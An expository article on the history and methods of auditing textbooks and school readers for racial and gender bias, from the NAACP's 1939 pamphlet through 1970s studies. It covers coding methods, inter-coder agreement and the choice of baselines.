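# Audits of bias in textbooks and tests, and their lessons for AI-generated teaching materials

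## How an audit of teaching materials works

An audit of teaching materials systematically checks textbooks, schoolbook stories, exercises or tests for bias, using stated rules. Civil rights groups and scholars in the United States began doing these audits in the 1930s and 1940s, and researchers in many other countries followed from the 1970s onward. They have examined how schoolbooks portray women and girls, racial and ethnic groups, religious minorities and older people, and have pressed publishers and governments for changes. More recently, researchers have applied similar checks to stories and exercises written by large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to write in response to requests. Audits usually report their findings as percentages, which mean little unless readers know what the auditors counted, how they sorted it and what they compared it with.

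### Forms of bias

Bias in teaching materials is a consistent pattern that leaves a group out or gives pupils a false, narrow or belittling picture of it. A reading series in which most of the girls are timid is biased in this sense, but one timid girl in one story is not bias. David Sadker's guide for teachers, *Some Practical Ideas for Confronting Curricular Bias*, lists seven forms of bias, most of which fit under four broader headings.

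Omission is the absence or near absence of a group. Sadker calls it invisibility and considers it the oldest and most fundamental form of bias. The Pennsylvania Department of Education's *Seven Forms of Bias*, which follows the same list, counts omission as bias because pupils may think a group that seldom appears matters less. Omission is also the easiest form to overlook, because there is no offending passage to point to.

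A stereotype is a fixed, simplified picture of what members of a group are like or do. *Characters in Textbooks* (Wirtenberg, Murez and Alspektor, 1980), a review for the US Commission on Civil Rights, adds that this picture fits widely accepted but often untrue ideas about the group. Stereotypes can be flattering, as in one of Sadker's examples, a man who is assertive and successful at work but whom the book hardly ever shows as a husband or father.

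Tokenism means including a few members of a group without giving them a substantial part. In the 1960s, American publishers first responded to complaints that their reading textbooks showed only white characters. Wirtenberg and colleagues recount that some of the new books looked as if an illustrator had colored an occasional child brown, and critics nicknamed them "color me brown" books. Sadker describes two similar practices. One is putting "Ten Black Achievers in Science" in a separate box while the main text ignores them. The other is putting a diverse cover on a much less diverse book.

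The fourth heading is distortion of a group's history. A textbook may report that women were "given" the vote and leave out the campaign that won it. Sometimes the distortion is in single words, as when a textbook says that Native Americans "roam" the land and white Americans "settle" it.

Correcting one form of bias can introduce another. An illustrator who adds black children to a cheerful, integrated street makes the book less exclusionary, but the book may now hide racial conflict altogether, a fault that Sadker lists separately as "unreality." James Banks, a professor of education whom Wirtenberg and colleagues quote, rejected the "color me brown" books partly because pupils who never read about racial problems get no chance to think about them. A book can therefore do well on one measure of bias and badly on another, and a single overall score would hide the difference.

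### Books, units and categories

Most audits rely on content analysis, in which researchers define categories, sort each character, picture or passage into them, and count the results. The encyclopedia article *Content Analysis* traces the method to students of journalism who measured newspaper columns early in the twentieth century, and to American research on propaganda during the Second World War. The method is meant to be exact and repeatable, so a second team applying the same rules to the same books should get nearly the same numbers.

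In *The hidden lessons in textbooks*, for example, Jehle, Groeneveld and colleagues (2024) audited nine books. These were a mathematics book and a language book each from Germany, Italy, Lithuania and the Netherlands, and a mathematics book from Romania. They chose the books that schools used most with pupils aged 12 to 13 and coded them from cover to cover. Nine books are a weak basis for ranking countries, which they also attempt, but a good one for describing what many pupils read.

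Brugeilles and Cromer (2009), in *Promoting Gender Equality through Textbooks*, a guide for UNESCO, criticize earlier studies for working from extracts instead of whole books. Someone who looks for sexist passages will find some, but will not learn how typical they are and will miss whatever the book leaves out. They also recommend covering every school year. In the primary mathematics books they studied from Côte d'Ivoire, Togo and Tunisia, girls made up a smaller share of the characters as the course went on, so an audit of the first-year book alone would have overstated girls' share across the course.

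Next, the auditors choose a unit to count, such as a character, a picture, a story, a line of text or a word problem (a mathematics or science exercise told as a short story). The choice can change the result. *The invisible obstacle to educational equality* (Blumberg, 2009), a review of audits from several countries, describes Miroiu's study of Romanian textbooks. Both sexes appeared on 45% of the covers, but only 13% of the pictures in the books showed girls or women.

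Jehle and colleagues counted individual characters in both text and pictures, skipping groups of unknown size such as "girls playing basketball." Of the 3,017 characters they found, 1,107 (37%) were female. This count gives a saver in an interest-rate exercise the same weight as the heroine of a long story, although 73% of characters appeared only once or twice and one appeared 137 times. The team therefore also counted mentions. Male and female characters did not differ significantly in how often each one recurred, so the imbalance came from there being fewer female characters.

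Auditors then choose the categories to code. Some cover manifest content, which anyone can tabulate from the page, such as a name, a pronoun or a stated job. Others cover latent content, which a coder has to interpret, such as whether a character is brave, dependent or the real center of a story. Counting who appears is mostly manifest work, and computer programs can now do much of it. Judging what people do, and how the book treats it, soon requires interpretation.

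An audit that only counts characters can be badly misleading. Blumberg describes Chinese social studies texts that included a woman who had been among the most influential leaders of the Communist Party. She appeared twice, once mending Premier Zhou Enlai's clothes and once bringing a guard an umbrella. A tally of women leaders would count her in the books' favor. Brugeilles and Cromer found a subtler case in the African mathematics books they studied. Boys and girls did broadly similar things, and the books mostly referred to both by first name, so the inequality between them was chiefly in their numbers. For adults, the inequality was also in how the books described them. The books usually identified men by their status, most often a job, and identified women by a family relationship much more often than men.

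To catch such differences, Brugeilles and Cromer advise auditors to list every character and record each one's sex, age, role in the story, clothing, objects, personality, activities and dealings with other characters, along with the words that refer to the character and the places where the character appears. They distrust ready-made labels like "high-status role" or "traditional role" because the result then depends on the culture and sensitivity of whoever applies them. Rudy, Popova and Linz (2011), in *Contributions to the Content Analysis of Gender Roles*, give an example from advertising. A well-known American coding scheme treats skimpy clothing as typical of female models, while people in some Asian cultures see modest clothing as feminine, so two careful teams could draw opposite conclusions from the same photograph.

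Even a character's sex can be hard to identify. In pictures, Jehle and colleagues relied on cues like long hair and skirts, so their coders may have counted some short-haired girls as boys. They acknowledge the problem but reply that children sort people by the same cues. That defense is reasonable if the aim is to measure what pupils see, though the audit still relied on some of the stereotypes it was measuring.

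### Whether the coders agree

The people who apply the categories, called coders, study written instructions, practice on sample pages, and then code some of the same material separately so that researchers can measure inter-coder agreement, or how often different people reach the same result. Coders must work separately. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, note that coders who discuss their decisions, or who have worked with the researchers for years, may agree for reasons that no outsider could reproduce from the instructions.

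The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two coders gave the same answer. It flatters them, because two people who labeled characters at random would still agree on some. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders label 100 characters as "active" or "not active," with these results:

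| | Second coder: active | Second coder: not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: active | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| First coder: not active | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

The coders agree on 52 + 36 = 88 characters, so observed agreement is 0.88. Chance agreement is what we would expect if each coder had assigned the same number of each label at random. Both would then say "active" with probability 0.60 × 0.56 = 0.336 and "not active" with probability 0.40 × 0.44 = 0.176, for a total of 0.512. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.368 / 0.488, or about 0.75. This means the coders achieved about three quarters of the possible agreement beyond chance.

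Conventions differ on whether 0.75 is good enough, as Artstein and Poesio explain. On a scale common in medicine, anything between 0.6 and 0.8 is "substantial." Klaus Krippendorff, an authority on content analysis, wanted more than 0.8 for firm conclusions and allowed tentative ones down to 0.67. He later called even 0.8 a low standard.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a category is rare. If 95% of items belong to one category and two coders label at random in those proportions, they will agree about 90.5% of the time, so a reported agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than guessing. In the European audit, Jehle and colleagues report most of their agreement figures as raw percentages, without this correction. Agreement on a character's sex ranged from 83% to 96%. If the trial pages had the same mix of sexes as the books, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.64 to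 0.91, which is respectable. For characters who break with gender expectations, such as a man baking a pie, agreement ranged from 75% to 96%, but only 6% of all characters received that label. Two coders who each applied it at random to 6% of characters would agree about 89% of the time. Unless such characters were much more common in the trial pages, the lower end of that range is no evidence that the coders agreed more often than chance would predict.

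Coders can agree closely and still be wrong. Artstein and Poesio compare them to two witnesses who share a prejudice and can therefore give the same false account.

### Compared with what

To judge whether a count shows bias, auditors compare it with a standard, called a baseline. For example, a hypothetical set of word problems might include 40 engineers, 12 of them (30%) women. If the baseline is equal numbers of men and women, the set has eight too few women. If the baseline is the current workforce, and women hold 20% of engineering jobs in the country where pupils use the set, it has four too many. If the baseline is the education ministry's hope that women will make up 30% of engineers by the time these pupils start work, the set matches it exactly.

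Chance also affects the count. If an author tossed a fair coin to decide the sex of each engineer, fewer than one in a hundred such sets would have 12 women or fewer, so the shortfall against equal shares is unlikely to be an accident. If the author drew at random from the actual workforce, about 9% of sets would have 12 or more women, so the surplus over the workforce share could easily be luck.

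A baseline of equal shares gives girls and boys the same chance of meeting someone like themselves in a textbook. A baseline drawn from the actual workforce keeps the book accurate, but also reproduces any inequality in the labor market. A baseline drawn from a hoped-for future lets a school system promote change, but shows pupils a world that does not yet exist. Blumberg suggests that Swedish textbooks, after long government efforts, may show men doing housework more often than Swedish men actually do. Counting can't settle whether that is a success or an inaccuracy, because the answer depends on values.

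Auditors have also used other baselines. In 1965 Nancy Larrick, a former president of the International Reading Association, compared the characters in children's books with the children learning to read from them. In many large American cities, more than half of those children were black or from other minorities, while the characters were overwhelmingly white. The gap would have been smaller if she had used the national population. Jehle and colleagues compared the overall share of female characters with 50%, but for jobs they used the book's own cast as the baseline. Women and girls were 37% of all characters but only 22% of the 545 characters with an occupation, so they were underrepresented in jobs even relative to their small share of the cast.

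Some findings hold under any reasonable baseline. Jehle and colleagues cite figures that put about 70% of European women and 80% of European men in the workforce. If the two groups are about equal in size, women make up about 47% of workers, and 22% is also far below that. In Miroiu's Romanian study, 1,306 pictures showed a recognizable trade and women were practicing it in 16 of them, at a time when more than half of Romanian women were economically active. The choice of baseline matters in closer cases, which become more common as books improve.

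### Intent, reading and harm

Researchers cannot tell from a lopsided count why a book came out that way. The author may be prejudiced, or may have followed habit, reused old illustrations or worked from a syllabus full of famous men. Knowing who the author is does not answer the question either. Among the primary school texts in Miroiu's study, 52% of authors were women, and she found no direct link between an author's sex and how fairly the book treated the sexes. To learn about intent, researchers have to talk to editors and read contracts and drafts.

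Content analysis also does not show how pupils interpret a page. The media scholar Rosalind Gill, quoted in *A multimodal understanding of the role of sound and music*, complains that we learn little about images from this type of research beyond how often they occur. Pupils' own experiences also affect how they read a book. In one Chinese study that Blumberg describes, half of a group of middle school students disliked the idea of a mother with a career, yet the students also disliked the nurturing housewives in their language textbooks and found them out of keeping with modern family life. They had evidently not fully accepted the textbooks' portrayal of women, though traditional views still influenced them.

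An audit of teaching materials alone cannot show whether they harm pupils. Jehle and colleagues suggest that the shortage of female characters might mean that boys benefit more from school than girls do. They cite other research in support, but they did not test the idea themselves, because they examined only books. To test it, researchers would need to run an experiment in which they give comparable groups of pupils different materials and measure what changes.

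## The first audits of textbooks, 1939 to 1969

American campaigners against racist schoolbooks began by collecting offensive passages, and researchers started sampling books and counting their contents some years later. In *High School Texts and the Negro*, written for a student magazine, Schneider (1935) examined textbooks from New York City's high schools and concluded that even a "cursory study" gave students reason to be wary of them. In 1939 the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) published the pamphlet *Anti-Negro Propaganda in School Textbooks*, which Wirtenberg and colleagues treat as an early statement of the problem. In a flyer from about 1940, the NAACP listed prejudiced textbooks alongside segregated schools and unequal pay for black and white teachers.

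The NAACP followed the pamphlet with a report on New York City's schoolbooks in 1941. It objected to music books that called black people "darkeys," literature anthologies that called them "coons" or "Sambos," and histories in which benevolent white Southerners developed slavery to civilize Africans (Zimmerman, 2013). Three years later a delegation of black leaders took similar complaints to the city's school officials, citing one history that described slaves as "happy" and another that praised the Ku Klux Klan for keeping "foolish Negroes" out of government. The delegates thought such passages could have come from the country's fascist enemies, according to Zimmerman's *Brown-ing the American Textbook* (2004). White satirists mocked some of these campaigns. Later in the decade, they accused black critics of the picture book *Little Black Sambo* of censorship and hypersensitivity.

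The delegates' main charge was that the books were false. Zimmerman notes that after 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, critics often cared more about a book's psychological effect than its accuracy. A historian can check a book's accuracy against the sources, but finding out its psychological effect requires research on pupils.

### The 1949 survey

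The first comprehensive study of minorities in American textbooks was the American Council on Education's *Intergroup Relations in Teaching Materials* (1949). A staff of ten under Howard E. Wilson spent four years analyzing 315 textbooks and related materials for the study, according to Marcus's *The treatment of minorities in secondary school textbooks* (1961).

The council called the portrayal of minorities "distressingly inadequate." Most references to black Americans concerned the years before 1876 and showed them as slaves or bewildered freedmen, and the illustrations were worse than the text. Textbooks portrayed Native Americans as cruel or noble, but almost never as people of the present day. Material on Jews dealt mainly with the period before the year 79, which could leave pupils thinking that modern Jews were the remnant of a dead civilization. The books described immigrants from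 southern and eastern Europe as coming in "hordes" and "swarms," and they hardly mentioned Spanish-speaking Americans.

Much of this concerns dates. The books discussed several groups only in passages about the past, which an auditor can establish with little interpretation by noting the years each passage covers.

### Motives and consequences

The council's study dealt with race, religion and national origin. In 1946, according to Wirtenberg and colleagues, Irvin Child, Elmer Potter and Estelle Levine produced the first study of how textbooks portray women and girls. They sampled 914 stories from 30 readers (storybooks used in reading lessons) published between 1930 and 1946. Females made up 27% of the central characters, a share too low for chance to explain. If each story had one central character and a coin toss decided the sex, the female share would almost always fall between 45% and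 55%.

*Children's Textbooks and Personality Development*, by Child and his colleagues, recorded characters' motives and the consequences of their actions, as well as who the characters were. Such a record can distinguish stories that look the same in a head count. For example, a girl who goes exploring adds one to the count of heroines whether she finds something or has to be rescued.

Girls and women in the readers were more often sociable and kind than boys and men, but also more often timid and unambitious. Other characters typically took care of them, and the researchers concluded that females were "in a relatively helpless position." Male characters tended to have authority. These findings required more judgment than the 27% figure did. They also describe only the stories, although the study's title refers to children's personality.

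### Had publishers responded?

Marcus, research director at the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish organization that campaigns against prejudice, set out to learn whether textbooks had improved since 1949. The question was pressing for the League because early in 1960 vandals, most of them teenagers, had committed about 650 acts in a wave of swastika painting across the United States. Benjamin Epstein, the League's national director, believed that better textbooks would help teachers counter young people's prejudice, though he did not think inadequate textbooks explained it.

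Marcus chose 48 of the most widely used social studies textbooks, on the advice of a national teachers' body and the school systems of six cities. They comprised 16 American histories, 16 world histories and 16 books on civics and social problems. He read all 48 for their treatment of Jews and of Nazi persecution, and a random half for their treatment of black Americans and immigrants. He judged each book by seven criteria:

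- inclusion: the information appears wherever it is relevant
- validity: it is accurate and does not mislead
- balance: it covers good and bad aspects alike
- comprehensiveness: it shows the range of people within a group
- concreteness: it gives facts and not platitudes
- unity: it comes in one place and not in scattered remarks
- realism: it is frank about prejudice and other social evils

He then took the council's criticisms one at a time and asked whether each still held.

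| Group | Criticism in 1949 | Marcus's finding in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Southern and eastern European immigrants | Negative terms such as "hordes" | Much better; 4 of the 15 books that covered them were still unfriendly |
| Jews | Mostly ancient history; sometimes called a "race" | Still mostly ancient history and persecution; no longer called a "race" |
| Black Americans | Absent from the present; shown as slaves and freedmen | Very little progress; 13 of 24 books omitted their present position |
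| Asian Americans | Implied to be racially inferior | Virtually no improvement; no balanced portrayal in 24 books |
| Spanish-speaking Americans | Generally ignored | 8 of 24 books mentioned them, none for more than a paragraph |

Marcus called this "marked, if uneven improvement," a generous description of the results in the lower rows of the table. Twelve of the 24 books mentioned the 1954 desegregation ruling, eight of them only in passing. Six named a living black American, but one named only a baseball player and another only two boxers. None of the eight American histories contained a photograph of black and white Americans together. One civics book had a map of what each group had given the country. On the map, the English contributed law and order and the Germans contributed orchestras, while the black figures picked cotton, sang spirituals and drove a wagonload of tobacco.

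Textbooks for the children of people who had fought in the war also covered Nazi persecution poorly. Nine of the 48 books treated it adequately, 22 played down or skipped important parts, and 17 left it out. Five of the 15 world histories that covered the period gave the figure of six million Jewish dead.

Marcus could show that textbooks had changed, but not that the council's report had caused the change. Zimmerman points out that by the Second World War era Americans had come to see European immigrants as less distinct and more "white." Textbook authors may have softened their language about Italians and Poles for that reason alone, which would also explain why portrayals of Asian Americans did not improve. The comparison is also imperfect because the council's sample included materials other than textbooks.

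Marcus's description of his method gives no figures for how often a second reader would have agreed with him, and his counts suggest that his categories were loose. He reports that 12 books mention the 1954 ruling but only 11 refer to the present position of black Americans, so he must have counted at least one book in the first category but not the second. He does quote the books at length, so readers can check many of his judgments.

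### A textbook withdrawn in Detroit

Neither report obliged a publisher to do anything. In Detroit, parents and activists instead put pressure on the school board, which bought the books. In *This Month in Black History*, the historian James Lewis describes how the Group on Advanced Leadership (GOAL), a local black organization, complained to the board in the spring of 1962 that its history books demeaned black people or left them out. The board replied that no better books existed. Lewis thinks this was largely true. Academic historians had been overturning the old myths about slavery, but publishers wanted books that they could sell nationally, and white officials who chose textbooks in the South would not accept the new history. GOAL therefore asked the board to tell publishers that it would stop buying their books until they treated the races with equal respect.

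In July the superintendent promised more suitable books for the fall. In September Frederick Henry, the son of GOAL's president, Richard Henry, started eighth-grade history with *Our United States: A Bulwark of Freedom*, which schools in Birmingham, Alabama, also used. An NAACP reviewer wrote that the book presented the black American as a "dependent, servile creature" whose one gift was for music. Richard Henry kept his son out of the class. When the superintendent refused in November to withdraw the book, Henry said he would go to jail before he let the boy return.

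The board gave way in stages. Early in 1963 it commissioned a supplement, *The Struggle for Freedom and Rights*, for middle schools to use alongside the book. Rise Up Detroit's *Education*, a history of the city's school protests, connects the new material to GOAL's threat of a citywide boycott. In November 1963 the board dropped *Our United States* from its approved list. By September 1964 it had chosen a heavily revised edition of the same book as the replacement. An academic historian had helped to overhaul the coverage of black Americans, using material from the supplement.

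Once a large customer insisted, the publisher supplied a better book in less than two years, although it supposedly could not. Pressure also came from outside Detroit. New York City's Board of Education had sent publishers a policy statement on minorities in October 1962, and in the summer of 1966 a congressional committee, the Ad Hoc Subcommittee on De Facto School Segregation, held the hearings *Books for schools and treatment of minorities* (1966). Lewis credits the Detroit dispute with leading most textbook publishers to review their books, and other cities to set rules for approving them.

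Southern buyers still mattered to publishers. Time's *Textbooks Big Drive for Balance* reported that most publishers insisted they did not print separate editions for North and South. They were not promoting their multiracial books hard in the South, though they expected sales there to grow. Some publishers' representatives wrongly told school districts that books bought with federal aid had to be racially balanced.

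Lewis also sees a problem that no purchasing rule could fix. Authors could add a black inventor or scientist without changing the rest of the book, but a full account of black history contradicted the book's story about the country. His examples include the phrase "a nation of immigrants," which implies that people came by choice. Marcus had approvingly quoted a textbook passage that described all Americans as immigrants or their descendants. By Lewis's standard, that passage is a distortion because enslaved Africans did not immigrate.

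### Larrick's count

Nancy Larrick, the educator who had compared the characters in children's books with the children learning to read from them, brought the matter to a wide public with her article "The All-White World of Children's Books" in the *Saturday Review* of September 11, 1965. She asked publishers about their trade books, which are for general sale and libraries, rather than their textbooks. Troy (2014), in *The All-White World of Children's Books*, quotes her main result that of 5,206 children's books that 63 publishers brought out from 1962 to 1964, 349 (6.7%) included one or more black characters.

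A book needed only one black character to pass the test. Far fewer books told a story about black Americans of the time. Chicago magazine gives Larrick's count as 44, or 0.8% of the total, and only 12 of those were picture books.

Larrick's 6.7% is the share of books with at least one black character, not the share of characters who were black. About one American in ten was black in 1960, but comparing the two figures directly understates the shortfall, at about a third, because most stories have several characters. If authors had drawn their characters at random from the population, about 41% of books with five characters would have included at least one black person, and about 65% of books with ten. The 6.7% may also be too high, because publishers had an interest in finding as many such books on their lists as they could.

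Larrick thought the omission harmed children of both races, and she accused publishers of taking part in a "cultural lobotomy." Adomako (2017) retells her example of how a book could become all white. A prize-winning volume from 1945 drew black children with popping eyes and bunions, and white children as cherubs with dainty feet. After years of complaints, the publisher removed every black face. This got rid of the stereotypes, but the book would then have counted among the 93% without black characters.

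### "Color me brown"

Publishers also tried the opposite remedy in the mid-1960s, bringing out more beginning readers with black characters and some photographic essays about black children. They heavily publicized each new "multiethnic" title. Many of these were "color me brown" books, which recolored some of the faces without changing the story.

Recolored readers had some merit. Marcus had complained that illustrations gave a false picture of an all-white America, and had praised a book that showed black and white people mixing as equals. Recoloring the characters addressed that complaint quickly. But it did nothing to meet his criteria of realism and comprehensiveness, because a child who differs from the neighbors only in color adds no history, customs or difficulties to the story.

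Joan Baronberg, a New York teacher and researcher, made this objection in *Black Representation in Children's Books* (1971). She argued that publishers' policy was to stress that all people are the same, avoid any mention of race and idealize integration. She thought this policy made minorities invisible again, even though the books now showed them, because it ignored real differences between people. Wirtenberg and colleagues call the outlook behind these books assimilationist because it expects every group to adopt the majority's culture. The alternative is pluralism, in which groups cooperate but keep their own cultures.

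James Banks, who had called the approach "expedient, superficial, and ineffective" in 1969, argued that democracy gives everyone, including pupils, the right to examine such problems and reach their own conclusions. His argument does not depend on proof that the recolored books harmed anyone. It leaves open how early such lessons should begin, which matters for books for six-year-olds.

Baronberg also worried that the remedy would end the pressure for a better one. She wrote that people had become "rather complacent" in believing that children's books were at last racially balanced. Larrick's measure could have encouraged that belief, since a publisher could keep a book from being counted as all-white by adding one black character.

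## Audits of readers, mathematics books and histories in the 1970s

Larrick had counted the books with a black character. In the 1970s auditors also recorded what the characters did: who solved the problem in a story, who had a job and who stood by watching. Feminist groups took up the work alongside civil rights organizations, teachers and doctoral students. By 1979 they had published several hundred more articles, according to Wirtenberg and colleagues. Many of the new audits resembled Child, Potter and Levine's 1946 audit. One of the most widely read came from a small group of women in Princeton, New Jersey.

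### *Dick and Jane as Victims*

In *Sex Bias in Education, Part 1*, an episode of the television program *Woman*, Phyllis Alroy, one of the women, explained how the project began. A mother who was appalled by her child's reader had asked others to help her find a better series for the local schools. They examined series from 16 publishers and found none they could recommend.

Women on Words and Images was a feminist group from the central New Jersey chapter of the National Organization for Women (NOW). According to Rutgers University Libraries' *Women on Words and Images Records*, its six permanent members had backgrounds in education, psychology, business and writing. After two years' work, they published the booklet *Dick and Jane as Victims* in 1972, naming it after the brother and sister in a famous reading series. It covered 2,760 stories in 134 popular readers. Time magazine reported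 sales of 20,000 copies, and several college courses used it as a textbook.

Stories about boys outnumbered stories about girls by five to two, so girls had about 29% of these stories. Child and his colleagues had found that 27% of central characters in readers from 1930 to 1946 were female. Their category differs slightly because it included adults, but the figures show little sign of progress in a quarter of a century. A local committee in Kalamazoo, Michigan, found a larger imbalance in twelve readers from its own schools, in which 80% of the leading characters were boys or men.

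The Princeton group also sorted stories by theme, classing a story as "active mastery" if the central character showed qualities such as ingenuity, bravery, perseverance, curiosity or autonomy. Males outnumbered females in these stories by three to one. In stories whose central characters were emotional, dependent or passive, females appeared more than twice as often as males. For passivity and dependency alone, girls outnumbered boys by six to one.

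These ratios mean different things once we allow for the shortage of stories about girls. At the booklet's ratio of five to two, a set of 700 stories would have 500 about boys and 200 about girls. If 400 of the stories involved mastery, split three to one in favour of boys, they would make up 300 of the boys' stories (60%) and 100 of the girls' (50%). If 70 involved dependency, with six about girls for every one about a boy, they would make up 10 of the boys' stories (2%) and 60 of the girls' (30%). Girls were therefore scarce in stories of mastery mainly because there were fewer stories about girls, but authors were much more likely to write about dependency when the story was about a girl. The calculation is rough, because the three-to-one ratio may include adult characters.

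The group found an even larger gap in jobs, with males in 147 different occupations and females in 26. If authors had treated the sexes alike, three times as many male characters could be expected to fill at most about three times as many kinds of job, but the actual ratio was nearly six to one. Alroy said that the women's list included "mother," princess, queen and witch, and that about a third of the entries were household work, such as cook, maid and governess. Unless the men's list was similarly padded, the gap in paid work was even wider.

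Mothers in the readers did chores and rarely had a job as well. Fathers had the more enjoyable role of building things with their children, taking them on outings and helping them solve problems. Alroy thought this picture of mothers was unrealistic as well as unflattering, since no mother in the books even went to a parents' meeting or hired a babysitter.

Women on Words & Images published an expanded edition in 1975 that analyzed new books from nine publishers. The group's own account, *Dick & Jane as Victims*, credits several of them with excellent stories about competent girls, but the ratio of boys' stories to girls' stories was essentially unchanged. Neither that account nor the review by Wirtenberg and colleagues, which takes its figures from the 1975 edition, reports how often two readers put the same story in the same category.

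### Mathematics and science books

Word problems are easier to audit than stories because a typical problem has only one or two people, each doing a single thing, so a coder has little to interpret. Henry Kepner, a professor of education, and Lilane Koehn, a high school mathematics teacher, counted the characters in 24 mathematics textbooks published between 1971 and 1974. Males made up 59% of the people in word problems and 62% of those in illustrations.

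Kepner and Koehn then examined three heavily advertised series from 1975 to 1977, two of them revisions of series they had already studied. In two of the three, the word problems now had more females than males. The illustrations had changed much less, with females rising from 38% to 42% of the characters. Cost may explain the difference, since an editor can easily change "Tom" to "Ann" but has to pay for a new drawing.

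Barbara Steele, another mathematics teacher, looked at what the characters did. In one series she counted 85 boys and 9 girls in strenuous activities. The boys and men rode horses, traveled and played marbles, while the girls and women collected shells, combed their hair and held dolls. Another series almost avoided the problem by leaving people out of its exercises, but its discussion of Olympic winners mentioned no women.

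An auditor who counted only the number of boys and girls could miss the pattern in Steele's first series. If the series had 500 of each, it would be perfectly balanced by Kepner and Koehn's measure, yet 17% of the boys and fewer than 2% of the girls would be doing anything strenuous. It therefore matters how an editor makes the numbers equal. Swapping names at random in the existing problems would have girls riding half of the horses, while adding problems about girls with dolls would balance the count without changing the roles.

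By the end of the decade, some researchers were measuring how often males and females appeared separately from the roles they were given. In *A Content Analysis of Sex Role Stereotyping*, Bulger compared third-grade social studies books adopted in 1980 with similar ones from 1970. She recorded the number of males and females, whether each had a primary or secondary part, and the surroundings in which they appeared.

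In *Biased Textbooks* (1974), Lenore Weitzman, a professor at Berkeley, and her assistant Diane Rizzo compared the illustrations in elementary school books for five subjects, coding the age, race and sex of the people shown. Science books had the largest share of males. Boys did the experiments and demonstrated the principles, while girls watched or had the demonstration done to them, such as getting an injection or having a ball thrown at them. Lois Arnold, a science teacher in New York, found much the same in two earth science series, where men read instruments and plotted weather maps while women and girls, if they appeared at all, looked on.

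Across all five subjects, females fell from 32% of the people pictured in second-grade books to 20% in sixth-grade books. This may reflect a growing share of adults in the pictures rather than worse treatment of girls. Adults rose from 28% of the pictures in first grade to 73% in sixth. Nearly all the women were housewives, while the men had more than 150 occupations. If girls were 39% of the children and women 13% of the adults in every grade, the shift from children to adults would by itself produce a fall of about this size. Alroy gave a similar explanation for the readers. The early ones were about families, which include mothers and sisters, and the later ones were about the outside world.

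Weitzman and Rizzo also found that 81% of the illustrations showed white people and 8% black people, when about 11% of Americans were black. The shortfall was much smaller than Larrick's figures had suggested a decade earlier, though she counted books rather than pictures.

### Black characters in readers and storybooks

Fred Turetsky, a New York City teacher, compared the occupations of black characters in 40 of the city's primary readers published from 1950 to 1960 with those in 38 published from 1970 to 1973.

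| | Readers of 1950–1960 | Readers of 1970–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Black male characters | 66 | 206 |
| Men in service work | 98% | 20% |
| Men in sports and entertainment | 2% | 40% |
| Men in professional work | None | 27% |
| Black female characters | 5 | 82 |
| Women working as maids | 3 of the 5 | 4% |
| Women in professional work | None | 23% |
| Homemakers | 2 of the 5 had no job | 48% |

The number of black characters had risen from fewer than two per book to more than seven. None of the illustrations in the older readers showed black people in a city or suburb, but 63% of those in the newer readers showed them in cities, suburbs, schools or businesses.

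Whether the new jobs were fair depends on the baseline. Far fewer than 27% of black men in the workforce held professional jobs in 1970, so by that standard the readers overrepresented black professionals. To judge whether the readers treated black and white characters equally, we would need the same percentages for white characters, which Wirtenberg and colleagues do not give. The 40% in sports and entertainment is hard to defend by either standard. Publishers had largely replaced the black servant with the black athlete or singer. Black women remained scarce, at 28% of the black characters.

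A group working for Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction took a less numerical approach. Bettye Latimer, who lectured in black history and literature, led five other editors, among them two social workers and an elementary school teacher. For *Starting out right* (Latimer, 1972), a guide to books about black people for young children, they reviewed 300 books then on sale. They thought some of these beautifully executed, and sorted what was wrong with the others into five patterns:

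- Romanticism: the author hides a harsh reality behind a pleasant picture. A story about Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and campaigned against it, stressed how genteel his master was.
- Avoidance: the author denies or skips the oppression. One book explained that Northerners kept no slaves because "it was too cold to grow cotton."
- Bootstrap: black characters hear that they must work hard and stay ambitious in spite of prejudice, and they overcome it by perseverance alone.
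- Oasis: one black child lives in an all-white world. In one story, even the black girl's doll was white.
- Ostrich-in-the-sand: the author alludes to discrimination without discussing it. A picture book showed a "No Blacks" sign over a shop door and gave no explanation, so a young child might think such signs were proper.

The cotton passage is also false, since Northern states did have slavery and New York did not fully abolish it until 1827. The other faults are mostly matters of emphasis, which a head count would miss. For example, the editors objected to a biography of Martin Luther King that never made clear what injustices he was fighting, even though such a book has a black hero on nearly every page.

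However, the patterns overlap. The story of Douglass's genteel master could equally be classed as avoidance or romanticism, so two people using the list might agree that a book was bad but give different reasons. The list is more useful to an editor revising a manuscript than to a researcher who wants percentages.

### Histories

The bias in some history books was much cruder. In 1971, Melton McLaurin studied seven state history textbooks from Georgia, Mississippi and Alabama. State committees had approved six of them. One book described slavery as "the earliest form of social security in the United States." Another praised the Ku Klux Klan for restoring law and order and said that it "did not ride often, only when it had to."

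Histories of the whole country more often distorted the past by what their authors chose to include. Janice Law Trecker, writing in the Council on Interracial Books for Children's bulletin (1974), complained that textbook authors preferred colorful women to important ones. Their accounts of the campaign against alcohol featured Carrie Nation, who smashed saloons with a hatchet, instead of Frances Willard, who organized the movement. They wrote lively passages about skirt lengths but little about women's work, although colonial and frontier farm households had depended on women to make cloth, soap, candles and much of their food.

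In 1949, the American Council on Education found that textbooks showed American Indians almost entirely in the past. Robert Moore and Arlene Hirschfelder found the same in 75 books for children under ten in 1977. Margaret Gribskov examined 44 social studies textbooks for a 1973 dissertation and found that many authors called Indian practices of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries "Stone Age" without explaining the term. They also wrote of "kings" and "chieftains" among peoples who, by her account, mostly governed themselves by consensus and gave no single man the right to speak for the tribe. Charles Swanson compared high school histories from the early 1960s and early 1970s and found that the later books still dwelt on Indians' "unfair" tactics in war without explaining why the Indians were fighting.

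Books had moved from neglecting Hispanic Americans toward portraying them in a narrow set of ways. In 1972, Dolores Prida, Susan Rihner and others studied 100 books about Puerto Ricans and found that the books portrayed them as uniformly poor and often in need of social services. The books also left out Puerto Ricans of African or Taíno descent, misrepresenting the island's population. John Gaines studied ten high school histories and found that they portrayed Mexicans as obstacles to American expansion.

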